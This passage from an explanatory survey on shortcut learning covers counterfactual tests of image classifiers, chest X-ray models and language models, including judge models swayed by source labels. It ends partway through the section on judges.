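Edited inputs can also correct a model while it is in use. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) covers two tasks, each with an obvious shortcut. In one, a model classifies solutions to maths problems as correct or incorrect, and the shortcut is a sentence at the end of the input, such as "I think this solution is incorrect". In the other, it classifies biographies as describing an attorney or a paralegal, and the shortcut is the person's gender.

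The method makes one version of the input for each value of the shortcut. A program swaps the opinion sentence in the maths inputs, and another language model changes names, pronouns and other signs of gender in the biographies. The model under test answers every version, and the method averages the answers.

Matton and colleagues show why this should work under certain assumptions. Write s for the value of the shortcut and p for the probability the model gives to one of two answers, here "paralegal". The log-odds of that answer are log(p / (1 − p)). If the model has learned the training data perfectly, and content and shortcut are independent once the correct answer is known, then

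log-odds with shortcut s = log-odds from content alone + λ(s)

λ(s) = log [P(s | paralegal) / P(s | attorney)]

where the probabilities in λ(s) come from the training data. The content term is unknown, but it is the same for every version of a biography. Subtracting the log-odds of one version from those of another removes it and leaves only the effect of the shortcut. The average difference over many inputs estimates the shortcut's strength, and no correct answers are needed.

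Suppose 95% of the attorneys in the training data are men and 95% of the paralegals are women. Then λ is −2.94 for a man and +2.94 for a woman, a difference of 5.89. If the content of a biography makes "paralegal" 90% likely, the model gives 32% for the male version and 99% for the female one. Their average is 66%, which is on the correct side of 50% but too low. Under these assumptions, equal weights always rank inputs correctly, but the probabilities may be wrong. Matton and colleagues can correct them by weighting each version by the probability the model assigns to its text. Their full method uses these weights only if the shortcut is strong enough and two other checks pass. Otherwise it uses equal weights.

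The change in log-odds captures effects that a flip rate misses. For example, a shortcut that raises the probability of the model's answer from 60% to 95% doesn't change the answer, but it raises the log-odds by about 2.5.

They tested six open models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, all much smaller than the leading models of 2026. The score in the table is the probability that the model ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other, so guessing would score 0.5. "Agrees" and "contradicts" show whether the shortcut usually matches the correct answer in the test. The fine-tuned models were trained further on data with a strong shortcut to predict both the input text and the answer.

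| Models and task | Shortcut agrees | Shortcut contradicts | Shortcut contradicts, answers averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, maths | 0.961 | 0.062 | 0.725 |
| Fine-tuned, occupation | 0.988 | 0.271 | 0.930 |
| Not fine-tuned, maths | 0.948 | 0.113 | 0.609 |
| Not fine-tuned, occupation | 0.814 | 0.762 | 0.792 |

Even without fine-tuning, the models followed the user's opinion about a solution far more than the solution itself, while gender had little effect. But they were also poor at grading maths, scoring only 0.619 with the opinion sentence removed, so they could get little from the solution's content to weigh against the opinion.

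Averaging lowers the score when the shortcut happens to be right. When the opinion agreed with the correct answer, averaging reduced the fine-tuned models' maths score from 0.961 to 0.725.

The method works only for a shortcut that someone has already identified, and it depends on edits that change only that shortcut. The equation also assumes that a shortcut shifts the log-odds by the same amount on every input. If a model follows the user's opinion only on hard problems, the average shift will understate the effect on those problems and overstate it on easy ones.

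## Texture or shape in photographs: a finding and its re-examination

A tester can change one value in a list of facts and leave the others alone, but an object's texture and shape occupy the same pixels in a photograph, so changing one usually affects the other. Two groups of researchers handled this problem differently and reached opposite conclusions about whether convolutional neural networks (CNNs) trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, rely more on texture than on shape. Two years before the star and moon demonstration, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, instead weakened one cue at a time.

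### A cat with the skin of an elephant

Earlier experiments had found that CNNs often recognise objects in scrambled pictures, where the overall shape is gone, but do badly on sketches, where the texture is gone. This suggests that CNNs use texture, but the failures could be explained equally well by sketches looking unlike anything in the training data. Geirhos and colleagues therefore wanted conflict inputs that still looked roughly like photographs.

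Style transfer produced these images by adjusting a picture until a trained network responded to it much as it did to two other images. The network's activity at each place in the picture has to resemble its response to the first image, such as a photograph of a cat, which keeps the cat's contours in position. For the second image, such as a close-up of elephant skin, only the combinations of channels that are active together have to match, regardless of where they occur. The result is a cat covered in grey wrinkles. A standard ResNet-50 gave one such picture a 64% probability of being an Indian elephant, and nearly all the remaining probability went to a lemur and a black swan.

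The researchers started with 48 textures and 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, in 16 everyday categories. A bottle has no typical surface, so its "texture" was a picture of many bottles side by side. They used only images that all four networks in the main comparison classified correctly. They made five pictures for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category, or 1,280 in total. The two categories were the same in 80 of these, which left 1,200 pictures where shape and texture conflicted.

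Ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Their instructions did not mention shape or texture. If the picture was the wrinkled cat, "cat" counted as a shape answer and "elephant" as a texture answer. The score leaves out all other answers:

shape share = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

| | Shape share (%) | Texture share (%) |
|---|---|---|
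| People | 95.9 | 4.1 |
| AlexNet | 42.9 | 57.1 |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2 | 68.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1 | 77.9 |
| VGG-16 | 17.2 | 82.8 |

None of the four networks had a fixed ordering with texture on top, since even VGG-16 chose the shape in about one in six counted answers. Several other networks also preferred texture, including one trained on a different collection of photographs. People preferred shape, and another ten people still showed a substantial bias towards it when the researchers told them to ignore the shapes and click on the texture.

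### Changing the preference by changing the training images

Texture is a legitimate clue to what an object is, and it becomes a shortcut only where it no longer indicates the right category. It works very well on ImageNet. Brendel and Bethge tested a network that can only combine evidence from patches of 9 × 9 pixels, which are far too small to show a whole object. The right category was among the network's top five predictions for 70% of ImageNet photographs.

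They then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the category. The patch network scored only 10% on these images. A ResNet-50 trained on them had a shape share of 81% on the conflict images, compared with 22% after ordinary training. The conflict images had been made with a different style-transfer method, so the network is unlikely to have merely learned the quirks of one method. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the preference for texture comes from the training data, not the network's design.

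The retrained network was more robust to most kinds of noise and distortion, but less robust to blur. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.1% to 60.2%. A network trained on both repainted and ordinary photographs, and then again on ordinary ones, reached 76.7%. Attention to shape may not have caused the greater robustness, since Burgert and colleagues cite later work suggesting that repainted images can make networks more robust for other reasons.

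### Preferring a cue and depending on it

Burgert and colleagues object that forcing a network to choose between two cues shows which one it follows, but not how much it relies on either. A network may follow a cue only because that cue stands out in the test picture. The test also leaves out colour.

They also criticise how Geirhos and colleagues made the pictures. Style transfer carries over colours and pieces of outline along with the texture, so an answer counted as "texture" may come from one of these instead. It also spreads the texture over the background, which gives texture an advantage because a CNN pools evidence from the whole picture. The icons people clicked on were also silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape.

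A control experiment in the original study supports the objection about the background. When Geirhos and colleagues filled silhouettes with a texture and left the surroundings white, the networks preferred texture less strongly. They considered these pictures harder to interpret because the texture and the shape are less clearly distinct. The objection about icons affects only the human results, so it could explain part of the gap between people and networks but not the networks' preference for texture.

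A network can prefer one feature but depend more on another, as an invented example shows. Suppose a network gives 6 points to the category indicated by a clear texture and 4 points to the one indicated by a clear outline. It chooses the category with the most points, or guesses among all 16 categories if none has any. In 100 ordinary photographs, every object has a clear outline, but only 40 are close enough to show their texture.

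| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Conflict images, both cues clear | texture wins every time, 6 to 4 |
| Ordinary photographs without texture | 100 of 100 correct |
| Ordinary photographs without shape | about 44 of 100 correct |

Without shape, the network still recognises the 40 objects with visible texture and guesses about 4 of the other 60 correctly. It always classifies by texture when the two cues conflict, yet it loses no accuracy without texture and more than half without shape. A conflict test therefore shows which cue decides when both are clear and disagree, while suppressing a cue measures how much recognition of ordinary photographs depends on it.

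### Taking away shape, texture or colour

Burgert and colleagues selected 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 in each of 16 categories. They suppressed overall shape by cutting a photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces. Using a 6 × 6 grid also broke up local shape, the contours of an object's parts. They suppressed texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but largely preserves edges, and they suppressed colour by converting the photograph to greyscale.

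Twenty people took part, and each saw only one version of any photograph. They chose from a list of category names instead of icons. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and some of the 12 networks kept, as a percentage.

| | Overall shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
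| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The network with basic training lost most of its accuracy when local shape was removed, but only about a fifth when texture was removed. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs are not inherently biased towards texture but depend mainly on local shape. Modern training reduced this dependence, more than doubling the accuracy that ResNet-50 kept without local shape. CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with text, came closest to human performance.

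In 88% of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, a network depended more on local shape than on texture. The exceptions included zebra, corn and stone wall, where one would expect texture to matter most. Networks depended more on texture in aerial and satellite images than in ordinary photographs, and they depended heavily on colour in several sets of medical images.

The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Geirhos and colleagues contrasted local texture with an object's overall shape, and their definition of texture can include small shapes, such as the bottles in a picture of many bottles. Burgert and colleagues count small contours as shape. For the ResNet-50 with basic training, removing the overall shape and removing the texture hurt performance about equally. Only removing local shape hurt it much more, so part of the dispute is whether small contours count as texture or shape.

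Shuffling also adds straight edges between the pieces. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues copied these edges onto unshuffled photographs. With an 8 × 8 grid, the edges alone reduced the score of the ResNet-50 with basic training to 54%, and shuffling reduced it to 7%. Lost shape explains much of the drop, but the edges explain a good deal of it too. They hardly affected ConvNeXtV2, which still scored 91%, so some of the difference between older and newer networks may come from how strongly these edges affect them.

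### Removing equal amounts

Another possible explanation is that shuffling removes more information than smoothing does. Suppose every photograph shows the invented network both cues, for a total of 10 points, and the network needs at least 8 to answer correctly. Smoothing that removes a quarter of the texture leaves 8.5 points, so the network still answers correctly. Shuffling that removes all of the shape leaves 6, so the network seems to depend on shape. But if each change removes half of its cue, losing texture leaves 7 points and losing shape leaves 8, so the network fails only when half the texture is removed.

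Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to make the changes comparable. They describe each picture with a fixed set of measurements that involves none of the networks under test. From these they calculate J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. Their index of damage is

SDI = 1 − J(changed pictures) / J(original pictures)

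If J falls from 2 to 1.5, for example, the SDI is 0.25, so the categories have lost a quarter of their separability. Jiang and colleagues blurred the photographs to suppress texture and warped them to suppress shape, each at many strengths. At similar SDI values, blurring reduced the accuracy of all five CNNs more than warping did. This is the opposite of the 2025 result and suggests that CNNs depend more on texture than on shape.

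The reversal leaves the question open, because Jiang and colleagues changed the methods of suppression as well as the comparison. Blurring also weakens edges. In their own check, it reduced one measure of edge structure to 57% of its original value, so it would also impair a network that relies on small contours. Warping keeps neighbouring parts of an object together, whereas shuffling separates them. Applying the index to the original shuffling and smoothing would show how much of the reversal comes from matching the damage. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the two changes they tested and agree that a preference in conflict images need not contradict a dependence in ordinary ones.

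A further criticism of the conflict images, made by Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, is that neither people nor networks can recognise the cues in many of them. When networks could answer with any ImageNet category, they named an image's shape 4% of the time and its texture 21% of the time, on average. When only the preselected categories counted, they named shape 20% of the time and texture 30%. Based on these averages, shape made up about 16% of the answers that named either cue in the first case and 40% in the second. Networks favoured texture in both cases, but the size of the preference depended heavily on which answers the tester allowed.

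Kim and colleagues also point out that a ratio doesn't show how well a network recognises either cue. A network that names 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that names 80% and 20%. The shape share may therefore rise only because a network has become worse at recognising texture. To measure the two abilities separately, Kim and colleagues built a new set of 6,000 pictures, with 10 categories that people recognise by shape and 10 that they recognise by texture. ImageNet-trained CNNs recognised 46% of the shape cues in this set and 63% of the texture cues.

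### A watermark that means "carton"

ImageNet also contains cues other than texture and shape. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) noticed that many of its training photographs of cartons have a watermark across the middle, giving the name of a carton factory or a contact person in Chinese characters, while none of the carton photographs in the test set have one.

The researchers added a transparent watermark to every test photograph, making counterfactual inputs that could be compared with the unedited originals. ResNet-50's accuracy on photographs of cartons rose by 40 percentage points, which suggests that the network had linked watermarks to cartons, because a mark that only obscured the object would not have helped. Its accuracy across all the photographs fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, but this is weaker evidence of the link because the watermark's characters also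 cover part of the object. The average probability it gave to "carton" rose by only 7.6 percentage points, so many of the new errors probably had another cause.

Much larger training sets did not remove the shortcut. CLIP models, trained on hundreds of millions of pictures or more, still recognised 12 to 16 percentage points more cartons with the watermark than without it. Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in one of the collections used to train such models.

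### When suppressing one shortcut strengthens another

In the synthetic images, most networks that stopped following the top cue switched to the next one. Li and colleagues looked for the same effect in more realistic pictures and named it after Whac-A-Mole, the fairground game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

Each image shows a car pasted onto a background with a second object beside it. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background matches the car type in 95% of the training images, and so does the second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Neither matches in only 0.25% of the images, or about 20 out of 8,000.

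The table gives accuracy in per cent. The middle rows use a method that gives more weight to groups of images with many errors. To form the groups, it needs labels for the background, the object or both. The last row shows Last Layer Ensemble, the researchers' own method.

| Training | Usual mix of images | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6 | 82.3 | 86.4 | 28.4 |
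| Reweighted by background | 96.0 | 91.8 | 69.1 | 39.5 |
| Reweighted by object | 95.7 | 64.3 | 95.2 | 40.8 |
| Reweighted by both | 91.6 | 80.7 | 88.0 | 75.2 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7 | 94.6 | 94.0 | 90.8 |

The results in the first row look more like a majority vote among three cues, the car and the two shortcuts, than a strict ranking. The network is usually right when only one shortcut misleads, because the other still agrees with the car, but when both mislead, they outweigh the car. A network that ranked the background first would have failed whenever the background misled.

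Reweighting by background made the network less dependent on the background but more dependent on the object, and reweighting by object did the reverse. The largest shift came from a cruder method, which discards training images until the labelled shortcut no longer predicts the type of car. When the labelled shortcut was the object, accuracy with a misleading background fell to 33%. The background still matched the car in 95% of the remaining images, so the network could rely on it instead. However, this method would leave only about 800 images, and the smaller training set may account for part of the fall.

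The effect was much weaker on ImageNet. Li and colleagues retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 on images with altered textures, and the drop in its accuracy from ordinary to stylised images shrank from 69.4 to 64.0 percentage points. Adding a watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 30 points before retraining and by 36 afterwards, but ImageNet has only 50 test photographs per category, so the difference is three pictures. All 12 existing methods they compared on ImageNet strengthened at least one shortcut, though often by only a few per cent. With five measures for each method, some small increases would be likely by chance.

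Last Layer Ensemble avoids the trade-off by training a separate last layer on each kind of altered image. Another layer estimates which alteration a new picture resembles and uses that estimate to weight the last layers' predictions. On ImageNet, this reduced dependence on watermark, texture and background all at once. Adding a watermark, for example, lowered accuracy by 6.2 percentage points instead of 25.4. The method requires a list of the shortcuts and a way to alter each one, but *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) points out that in real data any set of edits covers only some of the shortcuts.

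## Chest X-rays: generated images that change one thing

Researchers now use image generators to change chest X-rays in ways that nobody can by hand, such as showing the same patient from the other side. Medical classifiers need to be tested with such images because two older studies found classifiers that relied on traces left by the hospital for much of their apparent performance.

### Pneumonia and the hospital it came from

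In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained convolutional networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. They measured AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it. The AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on images from a hospital network in Indiana.

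Much of the first figure comes from telling the hospitals apart. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images were positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. As a result, about 92% of the test images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. Consider a program that ignores the lungs and scores every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. Given pairs of one image with pneumonia and one without, it ranks 73% correctly. In another 25%, both images come from the same hospital and get the same score, which counts as half correct. The program's AUC is therefore about 0.86.

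When tested on one hospital's images at a time, the network trained on both scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. It apparently detected pneumonia about as well in Indiana as within each of those hospitals, and lost only the benefit of recognising which hospital an image came from. The Indiana figure is imprecise, though, because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia.

A second network, trained to identify which hospital an image came from, was right on more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. It used the metal tokens that technicians place in a corner of the image, but most other regions also revealed the hospital, so covering the tokens would not have removed the cue. The pneumonia networks could therefore have used the hospital as a cue. To test whether they did, Zech and colleagues built training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and changed only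 how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the same hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The performance gap between familiar and outside hospitals disappeared when the hospital an X-ray came from did not help predict the diagnosis, and it grew as the hospital became more predictive. Results were less consistent outside the engineered sets. Networks did significantly worse at an outside hospital in three of five comparisons, but those trained at a single hospital did about as well in Indiana as at their own hospital.

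### COVID-19 and the letters in the corner

During the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a system using 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites and negative images from the NIH. Anything that differed consistently between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly. On X-rays from the Valencia region in Spain, the networks lost half their predictive performance. Simpler networks had the same problem, and so did networks trained on the Spanish images, although the positive and negative cases in that set came from one region.

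DeGrave and colleagues then edited some images by hand. They swapped the markers that show left and right between a positive and a negative X-ray. A marker typical of the positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and one typical of the negative images lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds, probably because the two sources positioned patients differently.

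Testing on images from an outside hospital does not expose every shortcut. Some of the positioning differences in the first set also appeared in the Valencia images, so part of the remaining performance may also have come from shortcuts. Zech and colleagues give a similar example, the chest tubes that doctors use to treat a collapsed lung. A network that detects the tube may do well at any hospital but miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

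Both studies are old and don't show how a current medical product behaves. Later work suggests that the choice of data matters a great deal. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used classifiers that each detect one kind of shortcut. It found differences in sharpness and contrast between the positive and negative images of COVIDx, a public collection made by computer scientists, but found no such differences in three collections curated by medical professionals. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) names shortcut learning as a major reason the first year of the pandemic produced so few clinically usable models.

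### How a generator redraws a scan

Unlike swapping a marker, which changes a small patch, changing the view affects the whole picture. In a PA view, the X-rays enter through the patient's back, usually with the patient standing. In an AP view, they enter from the front, often because the patient is too ill to stand. Xing, Rasal and colleagues built RadCF, a generator that redraws a scan in the other view (*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, 2026).

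The method treats an image x as the product of two things: the recorded variables a, here view, sex, age and whether there is fluid around the lungs (an effusion), and everything else about the image, u. It then takes three steps:

u = f⁻¹(x, a)  (work out u from the real scan)

a → a′  (change one variable, such as the view)

x′ = f(u, a′)  (draw the scan again with the same u)

Suppose an image's brightness is an amount u that varies by patient, plus 10 points if the view is AP. An AP scan with a brightness of 12 has u = 2, so its PA version has a brightness of 2. A second patient's AP scan at 15 becomes a PA scan at 5. Changing the view preserves the 3-point difference between the patients.

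In RadCF, an encoder first compresses the scan into a shorter list of numbers, z₀. A second network turns z₀ into z₁, a list that looks like random noise and plays the part of u. It learned to do this from mixtures of compressed scans and noise,

z_t = (1 − t)·z₀ + t·z₁

by predicting the direction z₁ − z₀ from the mixture and the recorded variables. To redraw a scan, the program follows these directions from z₀ to z₁ in 200 small steps, changes the view, and follows the directions for the new view back again. A decoder turns the result into a picture.

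Training such a generator from scratch takes more labelled scans than most hospitals have. Xing and colleagues therefore started with a model trained on 223,414 X-rays from Stanford and adapted it to the NIH images. With 5% of the NIH data, the adapted generator changed the view in 99% of attempts, compared with 68% for one trained from scratch on the same 5%.

### Measuring reliance on the view

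Xing and colleagues created a shortcut by choosing which NIH images to train on. In their most biased set, 81% of the PA images showed an effusion but only 0.6% of the AP images did. This reverses the link expected in a hospital, where patients with large effusions are more likely to be lying down. They trained effusion classifiers on sets with ten levels of bias, then used RadCF to switch every test image between the PA and AP views.

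Their change rate is the flip rate for the view. It rose from 11% at the lowest bias level to 47% at the highest. The effect of mirroring the image, shifting it slightly or altering its colours stayed flat across the levels, so the biased classifiers were not simply sensitive to any disturbance. The lowest level still had a slight bias, since 18% of its PA images and 10% of its AP images showed an effusion.

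In a second experiment, the researchers tried to remove the shortcut by adding view-flipped images to the training data with their effusion labels unchanged. The table compares this with other training methods under the strongest bias.

| Training | Change rate | AUC, real images | AUC, view-flipped images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.593 | 0.703 | 0.531 |
| Rare combinations duplicated | 0.468 | 0.734 | 0.581 |
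| Random crops, rotations and other distortions | 0.655 | 0.714 | 0.528 |
| View-flipped images added | 0.115 | 0.712 | 0.683 |

Counterfactual training cut the change rate from 0.593 to 0.115. The rate before counterfactual training varied widely between the five training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.197, which may explain why 0.593 differs from the 0.47 in the first experiment. Counterfactual training also lowered the standard deviation to 0.020. The reduction in the change rate is more than twice the larger standard deviation.

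The corrected classifiers depended less on the view, but they were hardly better at finding effusions in real images. AUC rose from 0.703 to 0.712, and simply duplicating rare combinations did better.

Xing and colleagues argue that ordinary scores don't reveal the shortcut, because AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 in the first experiment. Their results only partly support this. A classifier that used only the view would have an AUC of about 0.96 on images as biased as the most biased training set. Their classifiers scored far lower, so the test images were evidently less biased, and the falling score was a warning. But the flipped images were needed to identify the view as the cause.

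The change rate also depends on how close a classifier's scores are to the threshold between "yes" and "no". A classifier that predicts "no" for nearly everyone will rarely change its prediction, whatever cue it uses. Even at the lowest bias, duplicating rare combinations raised the change rate from 0.070 to 0.214, and a shift in scores towards the threshold could account for some of that increase.

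### When the causal assumptions fail

The three steps isolate the view only if u is independent of the recorded variables. In particular, this requires that no unrecorded factor influence both the view and the rest of the image. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that real hospital data probably violate this assumption, and that nobody can test it from images and labels alone.

In the brightness example, suppose severe illness adds 5 points of brightness, nobody records the illness, and in the training data every AP patient is severely ill while no PA patient is. The views then differ by 15 points, and the generator learns to treat the whole difference as an effect of the view. When it turns an AP scan into a PA scan, it also removes the signs of illness. A classifier that correctly relies on those signs changes its output, and the tester wrongly reports a shortcut. Adding such images to the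 training data with their old labels trains the classifier to ignore real disease.

Some evidence suggests that RadCF's images contain unintended changes. A separate classifier detected the new view in 99.6% of the flipped scans, but the original effusion status in only 72.6%. Some of these mismatches must be the classifier's errors, since it is far from perfect on real scans. It also detected the original status in only about 81% to 83% of scans whose sex or age RadCF had changed. Even so, we can't assume that every changed answer reveals reliance on the view.

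The generated images can also understate how much a classifier relies on the view. In one version of the generator, a simple classifier could recover the original view from u with an AUC of 0.967, compared with 0.5 if u were fully independent of the view. A redrawn scan may therefore keep traces of its old view, and the classifier being tested could respond to those traces instead of the new view.

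Xing and colleagues used one version of the generator to make training images and another to make test images, so that a classifier couldn't do well on the test just by learning one generator's artifacts. This precaution is sensible, but both versions rely on the same causal assumption, so a mistake in it would affect both.

The direction of cause and effect also matters when the edited variable is the disease. If an effusion confines patients to bed, a realistic scan of the same patient with an effusion would often be an AP scan. That changes two cues at once, the effusion and the view, so a shortcut test has to hold the view fixed, even when the resulting patient is unusual.

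### Searching for an edit that flips the answer

RadCF changes a variable the tester chooses, whereas a counterfactual explanation starts from the network's answer and looks for a small edit that reverses it. The edit has to be realistic, because an unrestricted search can produce faint noise that fools the network but means nothing to a person. Every successful search flips the answer, so the flip rate doesn't measure how much the network relies on a particular cue.

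Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, turned inspecting such edits into a training method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD). For example, a classifier for blond hair might have seen hardly any blond men in training. Searching for an edit that changes its answer on an image of a blond woman may then produce a blond man. A teacher, either a person or a more reliable model, recognizes that the hair is still blond. The method then adds the image to the training data with its original label and retrains the classifier.

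The teacher must be able to recognize blond hair but doesn't need to know which shortcut to expect. This is an advantage over RadCF, which can change only recorded variables. The method also measures progress by the share of flips in which the teacher agrees that the relevant property changed. Bender and colleagues report that it outperformed competing methods on five datasets, including slides of lymph-node tissue and rat ovaries, but none of the datasets contained chest X-rays.

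Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared CFKD with four other correction methods. They deliberately made the conditions hard, with few images, a very strong shortcut, and the same shortcut in the data used for choosing settings. CFKD improved performance most consistently. Both also worked on the 2025 paper, so this is not an independent confirmation.

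The study is mainly about correcting shortcuts, despite its title. It tested one tool for detecting them, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which makes an importance map for each image and groups similar maps. A group whose maps all highlight a corner tag, for example, suggests that the network uses the tag. SpRAy worked poorly when the cues were complex or when very few images lacked the shortcut. This is a serious limitation because all four competing methods require labels showing which images contain the shortcut, and labelling them by hand is often impractical. Choosing settings was also unreliable because the validation data held too few images without the shortcut.

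### From the report to the picture

Some medical classifiers read a scan together with a written report, so a tester may first want to know which of the two decided the answer. Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, search for a joint edit of image and text that flips the classifier's answer. They then test all four combinations of original and edited inputs, and record the log-odds of the original answer for each. Here is an invented example:

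| Image | Text | Log-odds of the original answer |
|---|---|---|
| edited | edited | −2 |
| original | edited | 3 |
| edited | original | −1.5 |
| original | original | 4 |

Restoring the image alone adds 5 points, and restoring the text alone adds 0.5. Restoring both adds 6, so the remaining 0.5 comes from combining them. The image accounts for 83% of the total gain, the text for 8% and the combination for 8%.

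Hasić and colleagues trained a classifier to label chest X-ray studies as normal or abnormal from their images and text. In 6% of the studies, they added a hospital's initials to the image as a sign of "abnormal". The image's average share of the effect was 18.8% without the initials and 77.7% with them, while the text's share fell from 71.7% to 15.7%. In one example, removing the initials changed the answer to "normal", but editing only the text left it at "abnormal".

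The shift partly results from how the researchers chose their cases. They kept only marked images on which the classifier had followed the initials against the other evidence, which made a shift toward the image almost certain. The experiment therefore tests the measuring method more than it reveals anything about medical classifiers. It is also small, with at most ten inputs in each group.

The method flags an answer for review if its shares are unusual for that classifier. It flagged every marked X-ray at a threshold that produced no false alarms among the unmarked ones. But a shortcut in most of the training data would look normal, so the method could miss it. An older method that doesn't generate realistic edits separated marked and unmarked X-rays equally well. The new method's advantage is that its edits show where the shortcut is.

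### Reliance on a cue is not its rank

None of these experiments establishes an order among several cues. DeGrave and colleagues found that both markers and collarbones affected the predicted odds of COVID-19, but tested them separately. Ranking the two cues would have required X-rays in which the marker suggests COVID-19 and the collarbones suggest its absence, or the reverse. Comparing the sizes of the two effects would not rank the cues, because each size depends on how large an edit the researchers made.

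The result for hospital initials comes closest to a ranking of cues. The initials overrode contradictory evidence in 97% of the cases that Hasić and colleagues tried, so they rank above that evidence, but this doesn't show how the cues below them rank. The shares for image and text don't show this either, because each contains many cues.

In the effusion experiment, a classifier that ranked the view above everything else would have changed its answer on almost every flipped image. Under the strongest bias, the classifiers changed their answers on an average of 59% of these images, so most of them probably didn't rank the view this strictly. We can't tell from this rate what decided the other answers, which could have been the lungs, the patient's age or a combination of cues.

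Even the most biased training set contained real conflict inputs for the view and the disease: 156 PA images without an effusion and 31 AP images with one. RadCF could generate more by adding or removing effusions, but these edits are much less reliable than its changes of view. The researchers' own checking classifier classified 66% of the effusion edits as successful, and six other classifiers gave rates between 32% and 47%.

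## Language models as judges: source labels that outweigh content

Developers often use one language model, called a *judge*, to grade the answers of others. The judge receives a question and two answers and picks the better one. The choice should depend only on the answers' content, but the input may also include a source label, such as "Response 1 was written by a human expert in the field." This label indicates where the answer came from, as a hospital's initials do on an X-ray.

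### One pair of answers, two sets of labels

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash judge pairs of texts, changing only the labels attached to them. They used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of questions and long explanations from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a test set for judging creative writing.

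The prompt contains the question, both answers and one sentence about each answer. A source label attributes the answer to a human expert, a human author, a language model or an unknown source. A date label dates it to 2025 or 1950. The researchers assigned the labels regardless of who wrote the answers. The judge returns the number of the better answer and a brief reason.

The judge evaluates each pair of answers twice. In the first run, answer 1 might have the label "expert" and answer 2 "unknown source". The second run swaps the labels but keeps the answers in the same order, so any change in the verdict must come from the labels.

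A hypothetical judge shows what this procedure can miss. It scores answer A 2 points higher than answer B for content, then adds 3 points to the answer with the expert label and 1.5 points to whichever answer comes first.

| Order of answers | Expert label on | Points for A | Points for B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | A | 6.5 | 0 | A |
| A, B | B | 3.5 | 3 | A |
| B, A | A | 5 | 1.5 | A |
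| B, A | B | 2 | 4.5 | B |

When A comes first, it wins under both sets of labels, so the labels seem to have no effect, but the verdict follows the label when B comes first. Marioriyad and colleagues kept each pair in one order, so they would have seen only half of this table. A preference for the first answer can hide a real label effect, but it can't create a false one, because the preference is the same in both runs.

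### Experts over humans, new over old

The *verdict shift rate* (VSR) for two labels a and b is

VSR = P(first answer chosen | labels a, b) − P(first answer chosen | labels b, a)

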